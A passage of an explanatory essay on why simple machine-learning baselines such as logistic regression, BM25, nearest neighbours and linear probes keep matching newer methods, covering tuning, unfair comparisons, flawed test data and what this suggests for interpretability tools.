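# Why simple baselines persist in machine learning, and what that predicts for interpretability tools

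## The simple methods and what it means for one to persist

In machine learning, a baseline is a simpler or established method that a new method must beat to show its worth. Most baselines fall out of use once something better appears, but a few have stayed useful for decades. People still predict outcomes from tables of data with logistic regression, whose central formula dates from the nineteenth century. Search systems still rank documents with BM25, a formula from 1994. Nearest-neighbour classification, which dates from 1951, is still used to find items that resemble a given one. The youngest of these methods is the linear probe, which is logistic regression applied to the numbers inside a neural network. It is now a standard tool of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes between input and output.

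Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to ask why such methods last. They keep building more elaborate tools and want to know whether the probe will remain competitive with them on AI systems more capable than today's. Other fields have longer histories to learn from, but those histories help only if "it lasted" means the same thing in each field, and often it doesn't.

### Fair comparison: tuning and the three kinds of data

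A researcher who trains a classifier splits the labelled examples into training, validation and test data. The researcher uses the training data to set the classifier's internal numbers, or weights, and the validation data to compare settings, such as how heavily to penalise large weights. The final score comes from the test data, which played no part in either step. Separate test data are needed because choosing the settings that score best on the validation data is a way of fitting to those data. If twenty equally good classifiers are scored on the same examples, the top score will be higher than their shared accuracy through luck alone.

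A tuned baseline is one whose settings the researcher chose with the same care as the new method's. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran five ordinary methods as baselines on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, trying ten settings of each method. For every task they kept the setting with the best validation score and measured it on test examples, 1,945 of them on average. They judged the new method by whether adding it to the existing methods raises the test score when a practitioner picks among them all by validation score alone. This comparison is demanding because a new method that does well in validation but poorly on the test lowers the result, as it would in real use.

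Their score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Computing the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold between yes and no, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative about any one deployed system, which needs a threshold.

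Even a clean test can overstate how well a method will work if the test examples come from the same source as the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a method is trained on and the data it is used on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind deliberately tested classifiers under such a shift. They trained the classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and kept long prompts out of the training and validation data so that the test would show how the classifiers handled an unfamiliar kind of input.

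### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a list of numbers x₁ … x_d, the features of one example, into a probability that the example belongs to the positive class. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Rearranging the formula gives log(p / (1 − p)) = z, so each weight is the change in the log-odds when its feature rises by one unit, and with a weight of 0.7 that rise roughly doubles the odds.

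Fitting means finding the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, which for a single example with label y (1 or 0) is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This penalty is small when the model gives the true label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Researchers usually add a second penalty on either the squares of the weights (L2) or their absolute values (L1, which drives many weights to exactly zero), and the strength of that penalty is the main setting to tune.

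A linear classifier is convenient, but its boundary between yes and no is flat. If the positive examples are those that have exactly one of two properties, no choice of two weights will separate them from the rest. To separate them, someone has to add the combination of the two properties as a separate feature.

The Belgian mathematician Verhulst invented the logistic function to describe population growth, long before it was used in statistics. Pearl and Reed rediscovered it, and Berkson brought it into bio-assay, the measurement of a substance's strength by its effect on living things. From there it spread through statistics. Cramer (2002), in *The Origins of Logistic Regression*, attributes its wide application largely to the personal histories and actions of a few scholars, which suggests that a method's persistence is not in itself proof of merit.

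### BM25

Text search ranks a large collection of documents against a query of a few words. The crudest approach counts how many of the query's words each document contains. Its weakness is that common words count as much as rare ones, and people phrase their queries in common words. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, found that in a test collection of 200 documents the average term in the vocabulary occurred in 9 documents, while the average term in a query occurred in 31.6. Deleting the common words made retrieval worse, and on another of her collections it cut the share of relevant documents that a search could reach from 75 to 25 per cent.

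Her solution was to keep every word and weight it by rarity. In the collection of 200, a term that occurred in 90 documents got a weight of 2, and a term that occurred in three got a 7. Those whole numbers approximate what is now the standard formula for inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf(t) = log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the term t. Why a logarithm? Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, gives a neat reason. The fraction n/N estimates the probability that a random document contains the term. If terms occurred independently, the probability of finding two of them together would be the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Adding up idf weights therefore measures how rare the whole combination is. Words do not in fact occur independently, and Robertson does not pretend that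 they do, but the argument at least favours the logarithm over other functions that would also give rare words more weight.

A search system can also count how often each term occurs in a document, its term frequency or tf, and multiply tf by idf. This product grows in proportion to tf, but a document that contains "nest" forty times is not forty times as relevant as one that contains it once. BM25 replaces the raw count with tf / (tf + k₁), which rises with tf but never exceeds 1. The constant k₁ sets how quickly it levels off. With k₁ at 1.2, one occurrence counts as 0.45, two as 0.63, four as 0.77 and forty as 0.97.

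Long documents pose another problem, since they contain more of every word. Some are long because the writer was wordy, which is a reason to discount their counts in proportion to length. Others are long because they cover more ground, and then the counts are honest. BM25 has a second constant, b, that splits the difference: b = 1 applies the full discount and b = 0 applies none. With dl for the document's length and avdl for the average length in the collection, the score of a document is a sum over the words of the query:

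score = Σ idf(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl))

For example, someone searches for "heron nest" in a collection of 1,000 documents with an average length of ten words. "Heron" occurs in 10 documents, so its idf (with natural logarithms) is 4.61. "Nest" occurs in 100, so its idf is 2.30. Document A is "A heron built its nest here." Document B is "Nest boxes: where to nest, when birds nest, and how to clean a nest."

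| | Length | "heron" | "nest" | tf × idf | BM25 (k₁ = 1.2, b = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 6 words | 1 | 1 | 6.91 | 3.75 |
| Document B | 14 words | 0 | 4 | 9.21 | 1.66 |

For document A the length term is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, which turns k₁ into 0.84. Each of its two matching words then counts for 1 / 1.84 = 0.54, and 0.54 times the summed idf of 6.91 gives 3.75. For document B the length term is 1.30 and k₁ becomes 1.56, so its four nests count for 4 / 5.56 = 0.72, which times 2.30 gives 1.66. Raw tf × idf puts the page about nest boxes on top. BM25 reverses the order, and would do so however many more nests document B contained, because its score can never exceed 2.30. (Working systems mostly use a slight variant of idf, log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), with nearly the same result.)

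Robertson, Walker and colleagues introduced the formula in *Okapi at TREC-3*, a paper for a 1994 search conference, by merging two of their earlier formulas, BM11 (b = 1) and BM15 (b = 0). They usually set b to about 0.75. They thought the results were slightly better, "at the cost of another parameter to be guessed", but did not publish a comparison of different values.

Later experiments found that values of roughly 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for b work well in many collections. Most people leave the defaults alone, which can be a mistake. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) used BM25 inside a search agent, a language model that issues queries, looks through the results and searches again until it can answer a question. Their documents averaged more than 5,000 words, and they chose k₁ = 25 and b = 1. With k₁ at 1.2, ten occurrences of a word in a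 document of average length count for about twice as much as one. With k₁ at 25, they count for more than seven times as much, which makes sense if a long document has to repeat a word often before it is plausibly about that subject. The change raised the agent's answer accuracy by 18.0% over the default setting. If someone had compared a new search method with default BM25 on those documents, part of any measured advantage would have come from leaving k₁ and b untuned.

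### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples without fitting a model to them. For a new example x, it finds the k closest stored examples xᵢ, usually by straight-line distance √Σ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)², and returns their majority label. The idea goes back to *Discriminatory Analysis*, a 1951 report by Fix and Hodges.

For so crude a procedure it comes with a remarkable guarantee. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any method could reach from the given inputs. Some error is usually unavoidable, because identical inputs can carry different labels; one minus R* is the noise ceiling, the best accuracy available. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that as the number of training examples grows without limit, the error rate of the rule with a single neighbour approaches a value R₁ that satisfies

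R* ≤ R₁ ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

and so is at most twice the lowest possible error. If the best conceivable classifier errs 10% of the time, copying the label of the single closest example errs at most 18% of the time.

The proof starts with a point where the positive label has probability η. With unlimited data, the nearest stored example is almost exactly at that point, so its label is effectively a second draw with the same probabilities. The two labels disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). The best possible rule picks the likelier label and errs with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η, so 2η(1 − η) equals 2r(1 − r). Averaging over all points gives the bound. Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the data, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs, one of them due to Stone, that the result holds for every distribution.

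The bound holds only as the training set grows without limit. With a finite training set and many features, the nearest stored example may be far away, and the bound then gives no guarantee. The method works in practice when examples with similar features tend to have the same label. This is unlikely to hold for the raw pixels of photographs, but much more likely for features produced by a neural network.

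### Activations, embeddings and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into the next. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector of activations per token at each layer. Kantamneni and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model in which each of these vectors has 3,584 entries. No single entry has an obvious meaning. The properties of the input that a trained network encodes in these vectors are called learned features.

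A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts some labelled property from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote it as

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of activations at one layer, W holds a row of weights for each class, and softmax converts the resulting sums into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes this is logistic regression exactly. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network untouched, which is why Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. The labels need not be the ones the network trained on: a researcher can probe a language model for whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

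A text prompt has many tokens, but the probe must give one answer. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the activations at the last token. Kramár and colleagues built some probes more complex than linear ones, but their simplest version computes the weighted sum at each of the n tokens and averages the results, f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ. With either method, a high score shows that a flat boundary in the activations separates the two classes, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that separation.

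An embedding is a vector that a trained network assigns to a whole text, image or other item, so that similar items lie close together. What counts as similar depends on the training. A network for search might be trained on pairs of questions and the passages that answer them, until each question lies closer to its own passage than to the others. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Dense retrieval, the main modern rival of BM25, is a nearest-neighbour search that ranks documents by the similarity of their embeddings to the query's embedding. It can match a query about doctors to a page about physicians even when the two share no words, in which case BM25 gives a score of zero.

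Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a chosen property or labels for it. An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a basic version it computes z = ReLU(Ax + a), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then a reconstruction x̂ = Dz + d. The columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most entries of z at zero, with either a penalty or a hard limit. The SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used had dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million directions; in one with 131,000, only about 114 were active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is active and give it a description, such as "mentions of living rooms". They hope that the directions correspond to concepts the model uses, and that a classifier built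 on a handful of them would be easier to understand, and perhaps more reliable, than one built on 3,584 numbers that have no descriptions.

### Four senses of persistence

In the strongest sense, a simple method persists if, when properly tuned, it scores as well as its newer rivals on the same test, within chance variation. Spärck Jones reported an early result of roughly this kind. On her three collections, idf weighting improved on plain word matching by as much as anything else researchers had tried there, including carefully built thesauri. She added that researchers had presented their results too differently to allow a rigorous comparison, a complaint that still applies.

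A method can also be less accurate than its rivals and still give the most accuracy for the resources it uses. Whether it does depends on which resources are counted: computing, labelled examples, waiting time or engineers' hours. A linear probe needs little extra computing because the monitored model has already produced the activations, and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them. Having a second language model of similar ability check every conversation could double the computing required. Someone with plenty of computing but few labelled examples might reasonably choose the second model, which needs only a written instruction.

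Other methods survive as parts of larger systems. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade that applies two thresholds to a probe's score. The system lets a request through if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. The probe only has to be right when its score is extreme, which is much easier than matching the language model overall.

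In the weakest sense, a method persists if researchers still use it as a reference point. They keep reporting its score because everyone in the field knows how to interpret it, even if the method loses every comparison. The linear model ranks low on TabArena, a benchmark of methods for tabular data, and remains useful because a complicated method that cannot beat such a low score has something wrong with it.

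In practice, a method can persist in one of these senses but not another, and the search agent of Hsu and colleagues is hard to classify. They tested it on a benchmark with 830 hard questions and about 100,000 documents. They compared it with an earlier agent that other researchers had released in two versions, one with BM25 and one with dense retrieval. All three systems below used GPT-5 as their language model.

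| System | Correct answers | Total cost | Needed documents shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, BM25 | 58.3% | $400 | 61.7% |
| Earlier agent, dense retrieval | 73.0% | $361 | 79.0% |
| Hsu and colleagues' agent, tuned BM25 | 74.6% | $95 | 62.7% |

In the earlier agent, BM25 was almost 15 points less accurate than dense retrieval. It didn't save money either, because the language model accounts for most of the spending, even though BM25 itself is a very cheap way to rank documents. In the new agent, the answers with BM25 are as good as those with dense retrieval (the difference is 13 questions out of 830, which chance could easily produce) and cost about a quarter as much. But the last column shows that the share of needed documents whose text reached the language model hardly changed, and it is still far below the dense retriever's. The new agent can page through up to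 1,000 results where the old one saw five at a time, it has a time limit, and it reuses stored computation to save money. Most of the gain seems to have come from changes like these, together with the tuning.

BM25 persisted here as part of a larger system that gave excellent accuracy for its cost. All of the new agent's runs in the comparison used BM25, so we don't know whether a dense retriever would have done better still. These numbers suggest that BM25 is sufficient, but they are poor evidence that it is as good as dense retrieval at ranking the right documents first.

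### A simple step in a pipeline that is not simple

It would be odd to call that agent a simple method just because one of its parts is a formula with two constants. A linear probe can be mistaken for a simple method in the same way. A probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights and an offset, and anyone can fit it on a laptop in moments once the activations are on disk. But those activations come from a network of about nine billion parameters that somebody first had to train. The probe is a simple final step in a pipeline that, from raw text to answer, is among the more complicated things people have built.

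Alain and Bengio could measure how much the earlier steps contribute because they put a probe at every stage of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The probe at the input was wrong 99% of the time. The probe after the last block of layers, which used the same kind of classifier and the same labels, was wrong 31% of the time. Some of that drop is an artefact of keeping the probes small. Each channel was reduced to a single number, so the probe at the input had only three numbers to work with, one each for red, green and blue. Comparing layers of equal width is fairer. Across the six successive blocks with 1,024 channels, the error fell from 77% to 51%, and the only thing that changed was what the network had computed.

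The network's layers rearrange the information in the photograph until a flat boundary can separate the classes. Logistic regression, which can draw only flat boundaries, then becomes adequate. The layers don't add information about the correct label. Each later layer depends on the photograph only through the earlier layers, so it can contain no more information about the label than they do. This result is called the data processing inequality.

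Logistic regression on a hospital's table of ages and blood pressures uses the same formula as a probe, but there the pipeline is simple nearly from end to end. People chose the columns, and each weight belongs to a named quantity. If the regression does well, a weighted sum captures most of what the columns can predict, whereas a probe's success is evidence about the network. The two successes could have separate causes, and either could end without the other. Unlike the regression on the table, a probe takes little compute only for someone who is already running the network, and a new network requires new activations and a new probe.

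A probe can benefit from the layers before it even if they are untrained. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network.

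## When the newer method's lead came from an unfair comparison

A simple method can seem to have outlasted better rivals when none of them was actually better. Several papers each report a new method that scores higher than the old one, and years later someone tunes the old method properly and finds that it matches them all. In such cases the old method persisted in the strongest sense, by being as accurate as the newer ones, and the question is why so many papers reported that it was worse.

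### The best of twenty tries

Two runs of the same training program rarely give the same score, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Suppose an old and a new method both score 80 on average, with single runs following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher runs the baseline once, tries 20 variants of the new method, none of which makes any real difference, and reports the best. Each run has a 3.6% chance of scoring above 81.8, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 52%. The best of the 20 scores 81.9 on average, so the researcher reports a gain of about 1.9 points even though the methods are equally good. With five variants the gain would be about 1.2 points, and with a hundred it would be about 2.5.

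A newer method can gain an unfair lead without any dishonesty when only the best of many tries gets reported. The tries may be 20 learning rates, or 20 points during training at which the researcher checked the score. Those 20 checks count as fewer than 20 separate tries because neighbouring points give similar scores. Choosing among the tries on separate validation data protects against both problems. But the tries may also be 20 research groups that each test one idea, with only the luckiest group writing a paper. No way of splitting the data corrects for this, because the other 19 groups' results go unreported.

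Metric learning trains networks to produce good embeddings. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that for years most papers in the field had no validation set. Researchers instead measured test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value.

Musgrave and colleagues then reran the comparison under equal conditions, with 14 training methods from 2006 to 2019. All trained the same network and differed mainly in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The contrastive loss of 2006 is one of the simplest. It penalises two images of the same class if they are farther apart than one threshold, and two images of different classes if they are closer together than another. For each method, the researchers ran 50 rounds of automatic search for good settings, using only the training classes, and then averaged the scores of ten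 final runs. The score below is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss, 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best of the 12 later methods | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

On birds, the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, scored highest. On cars and products, the best later methods led it by 3.7 and 3.1 points. The confidence intervals extend less than half a point either way, so these leads are too large to be luck and show real progress over 13 years. But the papers on the later methods had reported much larger gains, and many claimed a relative improvement over the contrastive loss of more than 100%.

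### Baselines that nobody tuned

Picking the luckiest run adds a point or two, but a newer method can more easily double a baseline's score when the baseline doesn't work properly. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores to a 2016 paper whose program used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images. For a batch of 32 images, such a program would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs. For another old method, the triplet loss, the same program set a key constant to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later authors copied the low scores instead of running the old methods again.

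Some papers gave their own method a better starting point. One widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 finds a correct nearest neighbour for 43.5% of the car images, compared with 33.9% for GoogleNet.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers from four conferences, published between 2015 and 2018, that proposed neural networks for recommendation. They could reproduce only seven, even after asking authors for missing code and data. They compared those seven with nearest-neighbour methods and with two simple methods that take random walks between users and items. The item-based nearest-neighbour method represents each item as a vector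 with one entry per user, and recommends items whose vectors resemble those of the items a user already has. For each baseline, they used an automatic search to try 35 settings on each dataset.

Six of the seven networks often lost to these baselines. The table shows four of the comparisons, for the networks CMN and NeuMF. The hit rate is how often the top five recommendations include the one item held back from a user's history.

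| Dataset | Neural network | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CiteULike-a | CMN, 80.7% | random walk, 82.3% |
| Pinterest | NeuMF, 70.2% | random walk, 71.1% |
| Epinions | CMN, 42.0% | same popular items for everyone, 54.3% |
| MovieLens 1M | NeuMF, 54.9% | random walk, 49.2% |

The first two gaps are small enough to call the methods equal. The Epinions result is worse for CMN, which lost to a list that recommends the same items to every user, a comparison the CMN paper had left out. On MovieLens, NeuMF clearly beat the neighbour and random-walk methods, but SLIM, a linear model from 2011, did better, at 55.9%. Nobody had noticed how well simpler methods could do because the NeuMF paper had varied only the number of neighbours in its nearest-neighbour baseline, and the CMN paper did not say how it had tuned its own. Other researchers then used NeuMF as a baseline, so beating it meant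 less than it seemed to.

The seventh network, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10 to 20% in every configuration. But its advantage over a tuned SLIM was at most 5%, and it had no advantage on one of the usual measures. In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

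### Flawed test data

A comparison can also be unfair because the test data is unrepresentative. One of the seven recommenders, SpectralCF, beat the best baseline by 50% on the MovieLens test set that its inventors had released. That test set contained far more popular items than a random sample would. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then drew new random splits, following the procedure described in the original paper. On these, SpectralCF's lists of 20 recommendations included 18.4% of the items that users had gone on to choose. The list of popular items did slightly better, and the best baseline reached 29.1%.

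Leakage is a subtler fault, in which information about the test examples gets into training. Crema-D is a collection of recordings of people acting out emotions, and its creators advise researchers to keep all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. If the same people appear in both, a network can score higher by learning how a particular face shows anger. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, found this fault in the evaluation of AUG, a method for combining sound and video presented at a leading conference that year. The evaluation also lacked a validation set. After Rheude and colleagues put different people in the training and test sets and tuned all the methods, a simple baseline did as well as AUG or better.

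They also retuned 18 other methods for combining several kinds of data, on nine datasets in all. The strongest had only a 30% probability of beating the simple baseline by more than one per cent. By their count, 21% of the papers behind such methods gave error bars, and none reported a systematic search for good settings.

### Gains that did not add up

TREC, a yearly evaluation of text search systems, releases document collections with queries and human judgements of relevance, so researchers can compare scores across years. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered the scores on these collections from 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008 (the count is from a companion piece, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues). Dozens of the papers reported an improvement over their own baseline,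 often a statistically significant one, yet the scores showed no upward trend over the decade. On one collection Terrier, a free search system that ran BM25 with automatic query expansion, beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

Many papers can report improvements without the best systems getting better, because each paper adds one new technique to a baseline that lacks all the other new techniques. Two techniques that exploit the same clue will each help on their own, but combining them will add little. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, tested this by applying six techniques for varying search results to the output of 71 search systems. A significant gain on a weak system was a poor predictor of a gain on a strong one, and some strong systems got worse.

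Researchers kept comparing new methods against weak baselines after neural networks arrived. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Lin took two new papers on neural ranking and reran the old methods on the same collection of news articles, Robust04. He compared them by average precision, which is 1 when every relevant document ranks above every irrelevant one. The best network in the first paper scored 0.297, and so did a carefully tuned combination of BM25 and RM3, another old method. (RM3 takes the documents at the top of a first ranking, adds their characteristic words to the query and searches again.) In the second paper, the best network scored 0.272, against 0.299 for BM25 with RM3. BM25 alone scored only 0.253 in both cases, so the networks did beat it and lost their lead only when RM3 was added.

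Lin had chosen two examples to argue that new methods were being compared with weak baselines. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, checked this claim against 109 papers that had reported average precision on Robust04 since 2005. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored below the median system from the original 2004 evaluation. In 60%, even the best result, including the new method's, was below the score of RM3 with its default settings. The highest score in any of the papers was from 2009.

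Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to the tuned combination of BM25 and RM3, which scored 0.303 alone. Only one of the five, DRMM, improved it significantly, to 0.315. The paper that introduced DRMM had reported twice the gain, from 0.255 to 0.279, over a much weaker BM25, so about half of the reported gain remained with the stronger baseline. Default settings can still produce a weak baseline in search, as Hsu and colleagues showed in 2026 by retuning BM25.

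### Rivals that could not win

Biologists would like to predict how a cell responds when they switch genes on or off, because there are too many combinations to test in the laboratory. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells for this and related purposes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep models on data from an experiment in which other researchers had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. The models could learn from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict how active other genes would be when each of the remaining pairs was activated.

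One baseline simply added up the two separate effects. With y_A and y_B for the logarithm of each gene's activity after activating gene A or gene B, and y₀ for untreated cells, it predicts

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀

and uses no data on pairs at all. All seven models made substantially larger errors. In a second test, on genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data, no deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response to all the other perturbations.

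The papers that introduced these models included comparisons with other methods, and the scGPT paper even had a linear baseline. But that baseline seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any gene it hadn't seen. Another method often used for comparison was never designed for unseen genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to avoid treating the deep models unfairly in turn by asking the models' developers to check their code.

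Other groups have reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, describe another simple baseline that outperforms the deep models. *Systema* (2025) reports that plain averages do about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. More recent comparisons have found measures on which the large models do better, and a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". Some pretraining did help. The best predictor in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' second test was a linear model that used a description of each perturbation learned from the same kind of experiment on a different type of cell.

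### Baselines written by a language model

Most of these re-evaluations took specialists a great deal of work. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model do the work. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that each presented a new deep learning method and were published since January 2024 in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, got five independent attempts at each task. In each attempt it could write one program and run it once, for at most 30 minutes, on four processor cores, with no internet access or pretrained networks.

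To compare tasks with different measures, they computed how much of the deep method's advantage over a trivial prediction the new baseline recovered:

share = (M_baseline − M_trivial) / (M_deep − M_trivial)

M is the score on the task's own measure, and the trivial prediction is either a constant, such as the average of the training data, or a fixed rule. For example, when the task is to predict the force of finger movements from neural recordings, the trivial prediction has an error of 5.59 and the deep method has an error of 1.95. A baseline with an error of 1.91 gets a share of (1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) = 1.01, slightly more than the whole gap between the trivial prediction and the deep method. This was also the median share on this task.

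Across the 36 tasks, the median share was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. In 12 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 crashed before producing any predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but does not change the median.

A baseline can recover 95.5% of a deep method's improvement over a trivial prediction and still be much less accurate than the deep method. On a task about the energies of carbon chains, the trivial prediction has an error of 11.2 and the deep method has an error of 0.254. A baseline that closed 95.5% of that gap would have an error of 0.75, almost three times the deep method's. When the trivial prediction is very bad, most of the gap is easy to close, and the last few per cent may be what a chemist cares about.

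The word "simple" in the title is also questionable, because Ellington and colleagues asked the model for a reasonable baseline, not a simple one. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. PyTorch, a neural network library, was used by 47, and some programs may have used both. The programs were all quick to write and needed little compute. They are good evidence that modest effort can achieve a lot, but weak evidence about logistic regression or nearest neighbours in particular.

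In at least 23 of the 36 tasks, the model read a description that stated the deep method's score. This probably mattered little, because the model could not access the test answers, each attempt had a single run, and an audit found no program that used the published score. Other advice in the descriptions could matter a lot. In a separate experiment, the model got the paper and the data without the task description, and its share on the finger-force task fell from 1.01 to 0.15. The missing description included an instruction to build a separate predictor for each person and direction of movement. Results hardly changed on the other three tasks common to both experiments.

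The study also took the deep methods' scores from the papers without rerunning them. A high share doesn't show that a paper's comparison was unfair, since the paper may have reported an equally good baseline. The deep method stayed ahead in 24 of the 36 tasks, and in six of those the baseline recovered less than half of the gap. All six involved raw sequences, molecular structures or atomic coordinates rather than tables of prepared features, although baselines did well on several other tasks with such inputs.

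### Re-evaluations can be unfair too

Corrective papers are also subject to selection. A study that overturns ten years of claims gets attention, while one that retunes the baselines and still finds the newer methods ahead may never be published. Some researchers guarded against this within their fields. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues took every paper that met their criteria, and Ellington and colleagues chose their tasks without looking at any baseline results. But researchers mostly re-examine fields where they already suspect problems. Six failures out of seven is a startling result for recommender systems, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate across machine learning.

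Old methods also gain an advantage when a new one is compared with the best of several. If a new network has to beat the best of five equally good baselines, and results vary by one point, it starts 1.2 points behind. In the recommender study, the baselines also got a fresh search over 35 settings, while the networks kept the settings their inventors had published. This was unequal treatment, though defensible because the inventors had chosen those settings for the same data.

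Even the best-known result in this literature needed correcting. TREC queries come in a short version of a few words and longer versions with a full description. Kharazmi and colleagues pointed out that Armstrong and colleagues had plotted results for all lengths against the best official scores, which mostly came from the long versions. On short queries, later papers had beaten the best official score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most of them had. Armstrong and colleagues had themselves found that scores kept rising on one task, which was to pick out the key web pages on a topic.

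Together with the leads that survived retuning, in metric learning and elsewhere, this shows that the criticism should be that there was much less progress than the papers reported, not that there was none. The use of weak baselines is not in dispute, and even Kharazmi and colleagues, who defended the search literature against the claim of no progress, found many of them in recent work.

### What an unfair comparison predicts

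When a lead turns out to be inflated, we learn how researchers compared two methods, but very little about how good the next method could be. A baseline that has faced only weak rivals may still lose to a strong one, unless it is already close to the noise ceiling. Document ranking results had been flat for the previous decade when, in early 2019, a few months after Lin's article, the newest neural models began to beat the tuned baselines on Robust04. The best of them scored 0.328.

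Judging by the record, if a new method leads by a few points over a baseline that was copied from an earlier paper or run with default settings, the lead will probably shrink when someone tunes the baseline, and it may disappear. The same prediction applies when a new interpretability tool beats a carelessly fitted linear probe, and researchers have already retested sparse autoencoders against tuned baselines.

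Unfair comparisons may also become a less common reason for simple methods to persist. A check that once took a research group months now takes a language model one attempt and half an hour of computing. If authors and reviewers make such checks routine, the simple methods that still match newer ones will do so because of the data or the features they use.

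## When there is little more to predict: logistic regression on tables

Even in a fair comparison, a simple method can match much more elaborate ones if it already uses most of the predictive information in the inputs. Two patients with the same age, blood pressure and diagnosis can have different outcomes, and no method can distinguish them using only those three columns. If a weighted sum of the columns already captures most of the information they contain about the outcome, a more elaborate method can improve predictions only slightly.

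This would explain why logistic regression has lasted so long in medicine and the social sciences, and many studies in those fields support the explanation. But logistic regression ranks near the bottom on the main benchmarks for tabular data.

### The noise ceiling

Let η(x) be the share of positive labels among all examples with inputs x. Always predicting the likelier label gives the noise ceiling, the best accuracy available from those inputs:

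ceiling = average over x of max(η(x), 1 − η(x))

The AUC has a ceiling too, which a method reaches by ranking examples in order of η(x).

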